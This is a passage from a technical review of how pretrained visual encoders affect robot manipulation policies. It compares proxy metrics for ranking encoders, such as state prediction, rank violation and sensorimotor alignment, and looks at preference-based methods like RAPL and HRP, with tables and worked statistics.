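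With simulated distractors, however, slots did worse than patches, with 21% success compared with 39%. The study attributes this to slot merging, in which a new object shares a slot with the gripper or the target because there are more objects than slots. Increasing the number of slots in the robot-video model from 10 to 20 raised success with distractors from 46% to 60%, but lowered it in familiar scenes from 76% to about 61%. Distractors therefore made little difference with 20 slots. The drop in familiar scenes probably occurred because spare slots split single objects into parts.

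The slots may also help because they give the policy fewer vectors to process, ten instead of DINOv2's 196, whether or not those vectors correspond to objects. A plain attention layer that outputs ten vectors would have been a good control for this.

### Fewer tokens, and an encoder that adapts

The number of vectors a policy receives seems to matter. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a policy with 48.9 million weights. It starts from a small DINOv2 encoder and uses learned queries, adjusted by the instruction, to compress each camera's 256 patch vectors into 48. It averaged 97.0% on LIBERO, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT, which has over 140 times as many weights. They then changed one part of the policy at a time.

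| Version | LIBERO success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv2, fine-tuned, 48 vectors per camera | 97.0 |
| All patch vectors passed on | 83.2 |
| Same encoder design, random starting weights | 78.1 |
| Pretrained DINOv2, frozen | 77.2 |
| ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 74.5 |

Success was 14 points lower when the policy received every patch than when it received 48 mixtures of those patches, even though the full set contains at least as much information. The scenes were familiar, so new distractors don't explain the drop. A small policy seems to do better when another component has already selected the relevant information. The method of compression also matters. When Chen and colleagues instead penalised the amount of information in the vectors, success on the instruction-following suite fell from 95.8% to 33.0%, which they attribute to the penalty suppressing instruction-dependent selection.

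The frozen row is evidence against the idea that reading the features is the whole problem. This policy already has a learned attention reader, and with DINOv2 frozen it did no better than with an encoder trained from scratch on the robot data. The frozen features may have lacked some detail these tasks need, or contained it in a form this reader couldn't extract. Fine-tuning can't distinguish between these explanations, because it lets the encoder extract new information from the pixels. Each version also used a single random seed, although most of these gaps are large.

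### Where the inference breaks down

If changing only the part of the policy that reads the features restores success, the features already contained the information. The box-and-can experiment meets this condition, and the slot comparison nearly does. Adding a time code, adding V-JEPA 2 features and fine-tuning do not meet it, because each gives the policy another source of information.

Even in clear cases, the conclusion depends on what counts as the encoder's output. R3M and VIP normally give a policy one global vector. If the last layer's feature grid encodes a block's position but averaging the grid removes it, the position is missing from the vector but present and unused in the grid.

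Restored success also shows only that the features contain enough information for the task as tested. That information could be about the box itself or its shadow. If something never varied, like the position of the can, the policy may have learned it from the demonstrations rather than getting it from the features.

Three readers failed to improve on CLIP's global vector in altered scenes, but this doesn't show that the information is missing, because a fourth might succeed. Information was missing when the compact policy ran without its instruction. On the suite where the image leaves the goal ambiguous, its success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what a competent robot would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random. Few of the failures in altered scenes resemble this case, in which no encoder or reader could have recovered the goal from the image.

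An encoder loses a distinction entirely only if two scenes that call for different actions produce identical features, which almost never happens when the features are hundreds of continuous numbers. In practice, the difference must also stand out from the changes that irrelevant things cause. For example, closing the fingers on a cube may shift an embedding by 0.01, while dimming a lamp shifts it by 0.02 in the same direction. A policy trained under only one lighting condition then cannot reliably detect the grasp when the lighting changes. Researchers could measure both shifts directly with a few pictures and no policy.

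## Which measurements predict that an encoder will work on a robot?

Comparing an encoder's output on a few pictures takes minutes, but testing the encoder on a robot takes far longer because someone has to train a policy on it and run that policy many times. Dong and colleagues put the time for one small ResNet on the 50 MetaWorld tasks at about 30 hours. Researchers therefore want proxy metrics, which are quick-to-compute scores that rank encoders before anyone trains a full policy.

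The most familiar scores, such as image-recognition accuracy, do not reliably predict success on a robot. Scores based on the physical state of the scene or on the robot's movements are better predictors. But most of the evidence comes from comparisons of only 3 to 14 encoders or models, and a score that works for one way of training a policy may fail for another.

### How to judge a proxy

A proxy gives each encoder i a score S_i, and running a policy gives it a success rate R_i. Most papers compare the two with Pearson's correlation,

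r = Σ (S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √[Σ (S_i − S̄)² × Σ (R_i − R̄)²]

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear trend.

Someone choosing an encoder cares more about the order, and about how much success a wrong order would cost. Mean maximum rank violation, a measure from the SimplerEnv benchmark, captures this. For two encoders i and j, the violation is

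V_ij = |R_i − R_j| if the proxy puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

The final figure is the average of each encoder's worst violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V_ij

Lower is better, and 0 means the proxy got every pair right. Here is an invented example with three encoders and two proxies.

| Encoder | Success rate | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
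| B | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The first proxy's only error is ranking B above A, although A's success rate is 0.10 higher. The worst violations are 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, which average 0.067. The second proxy ranks C above both A and B, so the worst violations are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.367. The proxies' correlations with success rate are 0.78 and −0.88, respectively. The top-ranked encoder is B under the first proxy and C under the second, and their success rates are 10 and 40 points below A's.

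The rank violation cannot exceed the performance gap between the best and worst encoders, so it is small on benchmarks where all encoders do about equally well. This makes values from different benchmarks hard to compare.

### Predicting the state of the scene

Dong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) score an encoder by how well a simple probe can recover the environment state from the encoder's features.

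The state vector contains everything the simulator provides. Each object has three numbers for position, four for orientation, three for the size of its bounding box and one for each possible material. The scene as a whole adds a lighting category, the robot's joint angles and the pose of its gripper. With N_o objects, M materials, N_j joint angles and N_e numbers for the gripper pose, the length is

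D = N_o(10 + M) + 1 + N_j + N_e

Two objects, five materials, seven joints and a seven-number gripper pose would give 2 × 15 + 15 = 45 numbers.

The probe first resizes each encoder's feature map to a 7-by-7 grid. For each object, it averages the cells inside a box around that object and applies one linear layer. A second linear layer predicts the scene-wide properties from the average of all 49 cells. Training and testing the probe took about 4 minutes for the ResNet and 12 for a vision transformer.

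The last step combines the results into one score. Let q_ma be how well encoder m reveals property a, as accuracy for categories and negative squared error for continuous quantities. The score is

S_m = average over a of (q_ma − min_a) / (max_a − min_a)

where min_a and max_a are the worst and best results of any encoder on property a. For each property, the worst encoder gets 0 and the best gets 1. The score therefore depends on which other encoders are in the comparison. It also stretches small differences: if all nine encoders identified the lighting 98 to 99% of the time, that single percentage point would count as much as a large difference in locating objects.

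The nine encoders were a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP, MoCo-v3, a masked autoencoder, DINO, DINOv2, R3M and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All were frozen in the main experiments. The four settings were MetaWorld, RoboCasa's 24 basic tasks, SimplerEnv's tasks for Google's robot, and its tasks for the smaller WidowX. In each setting, a policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task and received a written instruction identifying the task.

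The table shows each proxy's correlation with success, along with its average rank violation.

| Proxy | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | Google robot | WidowX | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State prediction | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.871 | 0.688 | 0.753 | 0.035 |
| Success after 5 demonstrations | 0.650 | 0.243 | 0.624 | −0.128 | 0.347 | 0.068 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.587 | 0.242 | −0.660 | −0.250 | −0.020 | 0.141 |
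| Segmentation | −0.268 | 0.527 | −0.475 | 0.048 | −0.042 | 0.105 |
| Shape bias | −0.905 | −0.291 | 0.633 | 0.286 | −0.069 | 0.093 |
| Depth prediction | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.027 | −0.483 | −0.071 | 0.096 |
| Error in predicting actions | 0.016 | −0.340 | −0.465 | −0.385 | −0.294 | 0.089 |

State prediction is the only proxy with a clearly positive correlation in all four settings. The averages near zero come from large correlations with opposite signs that cancel out. Encoders with more shape bias did much worse in MetaWorld but better with the Google robot, so shape bias would be useful for choosing an encoder only if the direction of its effect were already known. The last two rows are squared errors, so a negative correlation would mean that lower error goes with better performance, unless the signs had already been reversed. With either sign convention, neither measurement would come close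 to state prediction.

The performance of a policy trained on five demonstrations poorly predicted how one trained on 50 would do, partly because each five-demonstration policy had only five test runs per task, which made its results noisy. With full-length testing, the correlation in MetaWorld rose to 0.885, higher than state prediction's. In the other three settings it stayed between −0.04 and 0.35, and in MetaWorld the procedure took about 10 hours per encoder.

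Segmentation predicted success well only in RoboCasa, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's need for accurate object localisation. RoboCasa is also the setting whose test scenes differ most from its training scenes, and Burns and colleagues had found that segmentation predicts success in altered scenes. However, Burns and colleagues measured the encoder's attention without further training, while Dong and colleagues trained a small segmentation network on each encoder's features, including those of ResNets and an image generator. Because the two scores differ, segmentation's low average is not a failed replication of the earlier result.

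The leading encoders varied by simulator. Encoders trained on ImageNet did best in MetaWorld, DINO and DINOv2 were strong in RoboCasa, and R3M was strong in SimplerEnv. R3M learned from videos of people, so Dong and colleagues are wrong to credit its success in SimplerEnv to pretraining on real robot observations. Their own survey of earlier work describes R3M's training data correctly. Real indoor footage may have helped R3M in SimplerEnv, which imitates real rooms, but no experiment tested this.

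The correlation persisted when a simple three-layer network replaced the policy and when the encoders were fine-tuned in MetaWorld, even though fine-tuning changed their ranking. It was 0.727 on RoboCasa's navigation tasks.

### How much can nine encoders show?

A correlation from nine points is very uncertain. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval begins by converting r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

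which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n encoders. For the MetaWorld result, r = 0.691 gives z = 0.850, and nine encoders give a standard error of 1/√6 = 0.408. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.850 − 0.800 = 0.050 to 0.850 + 0.800 = 1.650. Converting back gives an interval for r of about 0.05 to 0.93.

State prediction might therefore be an excellent guide in MetaWorld or nearly useless. The same calculation for segmentation in RoboCasa gives an interval of −0.21 to 0.88, which overlaps heavily with state prediction's 0.19 to 0.95, so we can't tell from RoboCasa alone which is better. These intervals also assume that the nine encoders are a random sample of those someone might choose from, but they are a selection of well-known ones.

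The more convincing evidence is that state prediction did well four times, while every competing measurement failed at least once. The four results aren't independent, because they involve the same encoders. But the ranking of the encoders changed from one setting to another, and the state prediction scores changed with it. A score that measured only an encoder's general quality couldn't have followed those changes.

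The real-robot check is much weaker. Dong and colleagues reproduced two WidowX tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes, with a different physical arm. They trained policies on five of the encoders, with 100 demonstrations per task. State scores from the simulator correlated at 0.711 with real success, but with five encoders the 95% interval is −0.46 to 0.98. When they used an object detector to estimate the states from real images instead, the correlation fell to 0.532. The result is encouraging mainly because the real scene looked quite different from the simulated one.

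### Does the score measure relevance?

The state vector includes things that don't affect the correct action, so the score doesn't measure task relevance. Dong and colleagues tested a narrower version containing only the target object's state and the gripper's pose, which should have predicted success better if relevance were what mattered. Its correlation was lower in MetaWorld (0.615, against 0.691 for the full vector) and almost the same in RoboCasa (0.774 against 0.760), where its rank violation was slightly worse.

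Ranking encoders only by how well they reveal the lighting category gave an average rank violation of 0.071 across the four settings, which is better than ranking them by segmentation, shape bias or ImageNet accuracy. Lighting is a nuisance variable, so it can't be helping the policies choose the right action. The ranking probably works because encoders that preserve one physical property in an easily readable form tend to preserve others too.

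No single property ranked the encoders best in every environment. Object size was best in MetaWorld and RoboCasa, gripper pose for the Google robot, and object orientation for WidowX. Removing object position from the score raised the MetaWorld correlation slightly, to 0.733, but the interval of 0.05 to 0.93 is too wide to draw a conclusion from that increase.

Dong and colleagues also searched for the best combination of properties in each simulator and found correlations of 0.870 and 0.854. Seven groups of properties can form 127 combinations, so with nine encoders some will correlate well by chance. The full vector's correlation of 0.753 is more trustworthy because nobody chose its contents to fit the results.

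The main failure came from averaging. In the WidowX tasks, the masked autoencoder had a high average score because it was among the best at revealing objects' positions and sizes. But it was poor at the properties that tracked success there, and its policy did not have a high success rate.

### Training on the score

Training the same encoder with and without state prediction is a better test of whether revealing the state causes success. Dong and colleagues did this with five encoders in MetaWorld, using the combined loss

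L = L_policy + λ L_state

where λ sets the weight of state prediction. Both parts of the loss adjust the encoder. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a two-stage version that trained the encoder on the state first and on the policy loss afterwards.

| Encoder | Policy loss only (%) | State first, then policy (%) | Both together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 68.3 | 72.2 | 74.0 |
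| MoCo-v3 | 67.1 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | 64.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 76.5 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| DINOv2 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Every encoder improved, with gains of 3 to 7 points from joint training. With CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning levelled off at about 77% while joint training reached 81%, so state prediction did more than speed up learning. In two-stage training, the benefit remained after state prediction had stopped.

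This experiment supports a causal link, but the gain may come from extra supervision rather than from physical state in particular. The encoder was trained on exact labels from the simulator that the ordinary version never had. Training it to predict something else from the same images, such as depth, would show whether the gain depends on physical state or if any extra supervision would produce it.

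### Does the encoder respond to the gripper and the objects?

*Robots Pre-train Robots* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called manipulation centricity, which measures whether an encoder responds to the parts of the image that matter for the task. Unlike the earlier segmentation score, it separates the task's objects from distractors.

They use Grad-CAM, which estimates from gradients how much each region of an image contributes to a network's output, and turn the resulting heatmap into a mask. A segmentation network produces a second mask, covering the gripper and the task's objects, from a few points marked by hand. The score is the Jaccard index of the two masks, averaged over the demonstration videos.

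The correlation between this score and average success across 20 simulated tasks was 0.93. The results include six pretrained encoders: MVP, VC-1, R3M, HRP (trained to predict how hands touch objects), a version of R3M retrained on robot videos, and a new encoder called MCR. If the correlation was calculated from those six, its 95% confidence interval is 0.48 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues trained two of the six and designed MCR to raise the score.

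The heatmaps are also hard to compare across encoder designs. Grad-CAM was made to explain a classifier's score for one class. An encoder has no classes, so the heatmap depends on which output the researcher chooses to explain. The heatmaps also have to come from different kinds of layer in ResNets and vision transformers, because the patch gradients in a transformer's last layer are zero.

R3M's low score in this comparison is puzzling. It averages 57% here on the same five kinds of MetaWorld task where it scored 96% in CortexBench. The tasks can't be much harder here, because VC-1 averages 91%, close to its 89% in CortexBench. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a smaller R3M also averaged only about 53% on these tasks. R3M may have been run differently across the papers, for example with differently prepared images. If it received images in an unsuitable form, both its heatmap and its policy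 would suffer, and its data point would fit the correlation because of the image preparation rather than the encoder.

MCR gives better evidence that movement matters. It learns from about 36,000 recordings of a robot arm, using three losses. The first matches each image to the arm's pose and actions around that moment, the second trains the encoder to predict the action, and the third is R3M's time-contrastive loss. On three of the simulated tasks, average success was 83.2% with all three losses and 66.2% without the first. On a real arm, MCR succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 13 for VC-1, 11 for R3M and 10 for MVP.

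### Good answers, poor grasps

Vision-language-action models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Dozens of benchmarks rank the underlying vision-language models by how well they answer questions. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether higher-ranked models also control robots better.

They gave nine models the same small addition, less than 1% of new weights, and fine-tuned each one to output robot actions from a single camera image. The policies received no joint readings, so they had to get everything about the arm from the picture. The correlation between general ability and robot performance depended heavily on the benchmark:

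| Robot benchmark | Correlation with general ability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | 0.839 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| SimplerEnv | −0.358 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.194 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

Calvin is a simulated table where the robot follows chains of five instructions in a scene with new colours. The smallest model, Kosmos-2, was the worst of the nine on Calvin but the best on SimplerEnv.

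Even the strong Calvin correlation may mostly reflect a difference between model families. All six Qwen models outperformed the other three on Calvin. The general scores of those three were approximations, based on fewer tests and then lowered by an amount that was a matter of judgment, because the models aren't general-purpose.

The SimplerEnv result has the opposite problem, since noise can hide a real relationship. Each model had 24 trials in each of four scenes, so its average has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points. The nine models' averages have a standard deviation of less than 6 points. Chance therefore accounts for a good part of the differences between models that a proxy would have to predict.

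Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in a second experiment by training two Qwen models further on skills that sound useful for a robot, including pointing at locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot videos. The models improved at some of these skills by 15 to 60%, but all seven resulting policies did slightly worse on Calvin than policies built on the original models. Training sets that included depth and segmentation maps didn't help either. Improving a model's scores on these skills therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy.

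Training on actions did help. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict the movements in a set of real robot recordings, then built a policy on it and measured its success in SimplerEnv.

| Earlier training on robot actions | Vision encoder then frozen (%) | Vision encoder then fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 56.3 |
| Language part only | 28.0 | 56.3 |
| Language part and vision encoder | 45.7 | 59.4 |

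When the encoder was frozen during policy training, success rose by 18 points if the encoder had already been trained on actions, but barely rose if only the language part had. The original visual features evidently lacked something useful for control, or had it in a form the policy couldn't easily use. The recordings were real, so unfamiliar simulated images don't explain the original encoder's poor result. But the encoder was trained on the same recordings as the later policy, so this was partly fine-tuning. When the encoder could also adapt during policy training, the gain was only 3 points, which could be chance.

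### Similar pictures, similar movements

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) scores a model without training a probe, based on the idea that pictures calling for similar movements should have similar embeddings.

They take N recorded robot episodes and choose one moment from each. The image at that moment, with the task instruction if the model reads text, gives an embedding. The arm's recorded poses over the next h steps give a movement. For each episode, they find the k episodes with the most similar embeddings and the k with the most similar movements, then measure the overlap:

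m = (1/Nk) Σ_i |A_i ∩ B_i|

A_i is the first set of neighbours and B_i is the second. If k is 10 and an episode's two sets share three neighbours, that episode contributes 0.3. With 6,000 episodes, random embeddings would average only about 0.002. The score in the paper's results is a refined version that also accounts for how similar the neighbouring embeddings are.

To compare movements, Xie and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which can match a slow reach with a fast one. The difference between two arm poses is

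distance in metres + difference in angle in radians + difference in gripper opening

On these scales, opening the gripper counts as much as moving it a metre, and a 10 cm error in position adds only 0.1. An encoder can therefore do well by encoding whether the gripper is open and which way it points, without locating a block precisely.

Across 12 vision-language-action models, the score's correlation with SimplerEnv success was 0.717 (interval 0.44 to 0.91). It fell to 0.526 without five related models. The length of the movement hardly mattered, since the correlation was still 0.692 with only the arm's pose at the next step, a fifteenth of a second later. That pose is practically the same as the arm's current pose, so much of the result could come from how clearly the features encode where the arm is. I would be cautious about the claim that the score measures alignment with motion.

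Across eight of the nine models from *VLM4VLA*, the alignment score, calculated before any robot training, had a correlation of 0.681 with later success, while question-answering scores had a correlation of −0.154. Both correlations use the same noisy success rates.

The evidence from real robots is weaker than the headline suggests. Xie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.831 for five policies on physical arms, but they chose the movement length used, 110 steps, during exploratory analysis. The length they had specified in advance, seven steps, gave a correlation of 0.429, which could easily be due to chance. Another comparison reports a correlation of 0.999 for three models built on video generators, but the standard error 1/√(n − 3) is infinite when n = 3, so even a nearly perfect correlation is very weak evidence.

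### The same score under different kinds of learning

The most useful test for this question applies the alignment score to the 14 frozen encoders from Hu and colleagues, changing only how the policy learns.

| How the policy learns | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Cloning, smallest number of demonstrations | 0.677 |
| Cloning, largest number of demonstrations | 0.236 |
| Visual reward | 0.774 |
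| Reinforcement learning from task rewards | −0.193 to −0.002 |

The smallest number of demonstrations per task was one, or five in Robosuite. The largest was 25 or 50, closer to what most encoder comparisons use. So the score works best with far less data than robot researchers normally collect.

Xie and colleagues suggest that extra demonstrations let the policy compensate for weaker features. The alignment score, like the visual reward, compares raw distances between embeddings, and those distances matter less once a policy has enough data to learn its own weights.

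A state probe also learns weights, so it more closely matches cloning with plenty of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues' two correlations are consistent with this, and the one between ImageNet recognition and success with visual rewards suggests that recognition scores are useful in some settings. A direct test would calculate the state score and the alignment score for the same encoders at every number of demonstrations. The decline from 0.677 to 0.236 also needs confirming, because the intervals overlap with 14 encoders.

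Hu and colleagues' success rates for reinforcement learning varied widely between random seeds, and this variation, rather than a flaw in the score, may explain the lack of correlation.

### What 240 encoders showed in 2022

An older reinforcement learning experiment had enough runs to find a relationship. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 240 small encoders on images of a three-jointed robot finger and a cube. They then froze the encoders and trained more than 11,000 policies to reach for the cube or push it to a goal.

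One study tested how well a small network could predict seven physical properties from each encoder's embeddings: the three joint angles and the cube's position, orientation and colour. Encoders whose embeddings gave better predictions tended to produce policies that earned more reward. The cube's position and orientation accounted for most of this relationship. The joint angles mattered less, which makes sense because the policy received them separately.

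The choice of test images mattered when the cubes had new colours. If the encoder had seen a colour in pretraining but the policy had not, the ordinary prediction score still helped to identify good encoders. If the colour was also new to the encoder, the ordinary score no longer helped, but the small network's score on images that had changed in a similar way predicted success. This second score also predicted which policies would work on the real robot without further training.

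These encoders were all variations on one method, trained on images of the scene where the robot would work, so the results may not carry over to R3M or DINOv2. But Träuble and colleagues tested far more encoders than any later study of proxies described here. Their results are a good reason to test a probe under the new lamp or tablecloth before relying on it to predict what a policy will do there.

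### Why recognising a mug isn't enough

If a mug moves 10 cm to the left, its label stays the same, but a robot has to reach to a different place. An encoder could therefore discard the mug's position without losing recognition accuracy. Encoders that recognise objects well often keep some position information anyway, which may be why ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.587 with robot performance in MetaWorld. But high ImageNet accuracy doesn't guarantee that an encoder keeps this information, and with the Google robot the correlation was −0.660.

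Scores based on state or movement get worse when the mug's position is harder to recover from the encoder's features, which would also hurt the policy. For behaviour cloning with a few dozen demonstrations in familiar scenes, state prediction has the best support of the scores compared here. With a single demonstration or a visual reward, the alignment score is a reasonable choice. For altered scenes, a probe needs images with the same kind of alteration. Manipulation centricity looks promising but needs testing on encoders that its designers didn't train.

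Even the best of these scores would not predict the block policy's failure. The block's position and the table's brightness could both be decoded perfectly from its encoder's output, so the encoder would get a perfect score for state prediction.

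## Do these encoders represent what people care about?

All of those scores are meant to predict success, but success checks often don't measure how the robot did the job. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk, and it can go around an open laptop or straight over it. A benchmark would count both routes as successes because the cup arrives full either way, but most people would stop a robot that carried coffee over the laptop.

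The laptop's position is a human-relevant feature, meaning that a person would use it to judge how the task should be done. It isn't task-relevant if only success counts and the cup travels high enough to clear the screen. A policy could succeed every time even if its encoder left the laptop out of its output, so a 100% success rate is not evidence that the encoder distinguishes the two routes.

Careful demonstrations only partly solve this problem. If the expert always steers around the laptop, and the laptop's position changes each time, a policy has to know where the laptop is to copy the expert. But a policy that fails to learn this and passes over the keyboard will still get a full score.

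### A definition of a match

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define what it would mean for a robot's features to match a person's. They assume that people judge a scene using a compact mental summary of it, φ_H, and they look for the encoder φ_R that maximises

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over all situations, o_R is what the robot's sensors record, and o_H is what the person perceives. F is a matrix that maps the robot's features to the person's, dim(φ_R) is the length of the robot's embedding, and λ is a weight the designer chooses.

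The formula combines three conditions. The robot's features should contain everything the person's judgement depends on, they should contain little else, and the translation should be easy, which is why F is linear. Bobu and colleagues add a fourth condition, that people should be able to understand the robot's representation. This condition has no term in the formula because they expect it to follow almost automatically from an easy translation.

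Suppose a person tracks how far the cup still has to go and whether it is over the laptop (1 if so, 0 if not). The cup is over the laptop in 20 of 100 situations. One encoder outputs only the distance and a constant. If the distance doesn't help predict whether the cup is over the laptop, the best guess is always 0.2, and the total squared error is 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2² = 16, so this encoder scores −16 − 2λ. A second encoder outputs the distance, the constant, the laptop signal and seven irrelevant numbers, so it scores −10λ. The second encoder scores higher if λ is below 2. If λ is above 2, the encoder that omits the laptop scores higher.

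Embedding length is also a crude measure of irrelevant content, since a short embedding can encode nothing but lighting. And because F can rescale every feature, the formula doesn't account for how prominent a feature is, which was decisive for the block policy.

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found only a few that had measured a match in this way, none of which tested R3M, MVP or VIP. In one study, features that a person had taught the robot one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, though the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. Bobu and colleagues are sceptical of encoders trained on substitute tasks, such as reconstructing images. Designers choose those tasks to avoid needing human labels, and the resulting features needn't correspond to anything a person has in mind.

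### Which two are alike?

Nobody can read φ_H directly, but people can compare behaviours. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show people three robot movements, ask which two are most alike, and train a representation on the answers. The same kind of question can test an existing encoder. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, describe an encoder by all the triplets of videos i, j and k for which

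d(φ(o_i), φ(o_j)) < d(φ(o_i), φ(o_k))

where d is the distance between two embedded videos. An encoder matches a person to the extent that its distances put the same videos closer together. A simple score would be the share of triplets on which they agree, with 50% expected by chance.

The triplet test can disagree with the linear test. Suppose an encoder outputs one number for whether the cup passed over the laptop and another for the brightness of the room. Video A, at (0, 5), shows the cup going around the laptop in a bright room. Video B, at (0, 0), shows the same route in a dark room, and video C, at (1, 5), shows the cup passing over the laptop in a bright room. A person would probably pair A with B, but in the embedding A is 5 away from B and only 1 away from C, so the encoder fails the triplet test. It still passes the linear test, because a weighted sum of the two numbers recovers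 the route perfectly.

The linear test is the better guide for cloned policies, which learn their own weights, and the triplet test for visual rewards, which don't.

### Retraining an encoder on preferences

Tian and colleagues use comparisons to retrain an encoder, in a method called RAPL. Someone ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. If the order is i, j, k, the method treats i as more like j than like k and adjusts the encoder to raise

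P = exp(−d_ij) / [exp(−d_ij) + exp(−d_ik)]

Here d_ij is the distance between the matched frames of videos i and j, computed much as in the visual reward that Hu and colleagues tested. If d_ij is 1 and d_ik is 3, P is 0.88.

Because RAPL learns from rankings of videos, it learns how good a behaviour is more than what kind of behaviour it is. A robot that spills the coffee and one that passes over the laptop might rank equally low, but few people would call their behaviour similar.

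Tian and colleagues took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a linear layer that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that new layer, using 150 ranked triplets. A formula ranked the triplets in place of a person.

One of their simulated tasks resembles the laptop problem. A robot pushes an object to a goal, and the formula subtracts 2 points whenever the object comes too close to a forbidden zone. Robots that learned from RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly as often as those that learned from the formula. Tian and colleagues had fine-tuned another encoder on 500 demonstrations to line up corresponding moments in different videos. That encoder gave high rewards to a robot that made progress by going through the forbidden zone.

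They tested R3M and MVP on a different task, in which a simulated Franka arm pushes two objects to a goal and the formula gives a higher reward for pushing them together. The table shows the rank correlation between each visual reward and the formula over 100 videos, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Source of the reward | Two objects | Added distractors | Different robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
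| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Network trained to predict the reward directly | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MVP, fine-tuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet ResNet | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

With two objects, policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, while those trained on other visual rewards had success rates not much above 10% at best. RAPL still reached about 45% with only 25 rankings.

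These results are weaker evidence against R3M and MVP than they seem. RAPL's reward was computed from a frozen ImageNet network followed by one linear layer trained on preferences. Without preference training, the same kind of network had a correlation of −0.09. The ImageNet features therefore already contained information about the preferred behaviour that a linear layer could extract, but this information had little influence on the distances between features. R3M and MVP might improve just as much with a preference-trained layer, but the comparison doesn't test this.

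The success rates are also hard to interpret, because a policy could fail by pushing the objects to the goal one at a time or by never moving them. Hu and colleagues had found that R3M gives poor visual rewards even on ordinary tasks, so its failure here may have little to do with preferences. The correlation is an imperfect measure too. If a robot copied the expert exactly, every frame would match perfectly and the visual reward would stay flat, while the formula's reward would rise as the objects neared the goal.

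### Cups, forks and a bag of chips

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, ran a similar comparison with a real robot arm and real human rankings. The robot first learned each task from 100 demonstrations that mixed several ways of doing it. It could pick up a cup, but it touched the inside, and the user wanted it to use the handle. It also squeezed a bag of chips in the middle instead of holding the edges, and held a fork by the tines instead of the handle.

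Twenty rankings per task were enough to train RAPL, which then produced 200 more for fine-tuning the policy. R3M and MVP also produced rankings, but without any preference training. The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 set-ups per task, and the table shows the share judged good.

| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
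| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

RAPL averages 67%, MVP 37%, R3M 17% and the original policy 27%. Each average comes from 45 trials, and RAPL's lead over MVP is about three times its standard error. The differences between the original policy and the MVP and R3M versions could be due to chance.

The original policy is a real example of the problem with the robot that carries coffee over a laptop, since it could do much of the work in ways the user disliked. This doesn't show that its encoder was at fault, because the policy probably learned the unwanted grips from the demonstrations. But distances in the R3M and MVP embeddings were little or no help in telling good grips from bad ones.

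### Hands, contacts and objects

Ranking videos for every new task takes time. Srirama, Dasari and colleagues (2024), in *HRP*, get their labels from what people do on camera. They take 150,000 clips from Ego4D and train an existing encoder to predict three things from a single frame: where the person will touch an object (c), where their wrist will be about 30 frames later (h), and a box around the object they will use (b). Existing detection networks supply the labels. With f for the encoder, I for the frame, and p for small prediction layers, the loss is

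L = 0.005‖c − p_c(f(I))‖ + 0.5‖h − p_h(f(I))‖ + 0.05‖b − p_b(f(I))‖

Only the encoder's normalisation layers change during this training. Updating all of the weights usually gave worse results.

Srirama and colleagues applied this to six encoders, including MVP, VC-1, CLIP and DINO, and then fine-tuned each on 50 demonstrations per task. Average success at toasting, pouring and stacking rose for all six, from both camera positions. To check whether extra training on these clips alone explained the gain, they trained three of the encoders on the same clips to name the objects instead.

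| Starting encoder | Hands, contacts and objects (%) | Object names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, Ego4D | 73 | 28 |
| Masked autoencoder, ImageNet | 64 | 35 |
| CLIP | 48 | 24 |

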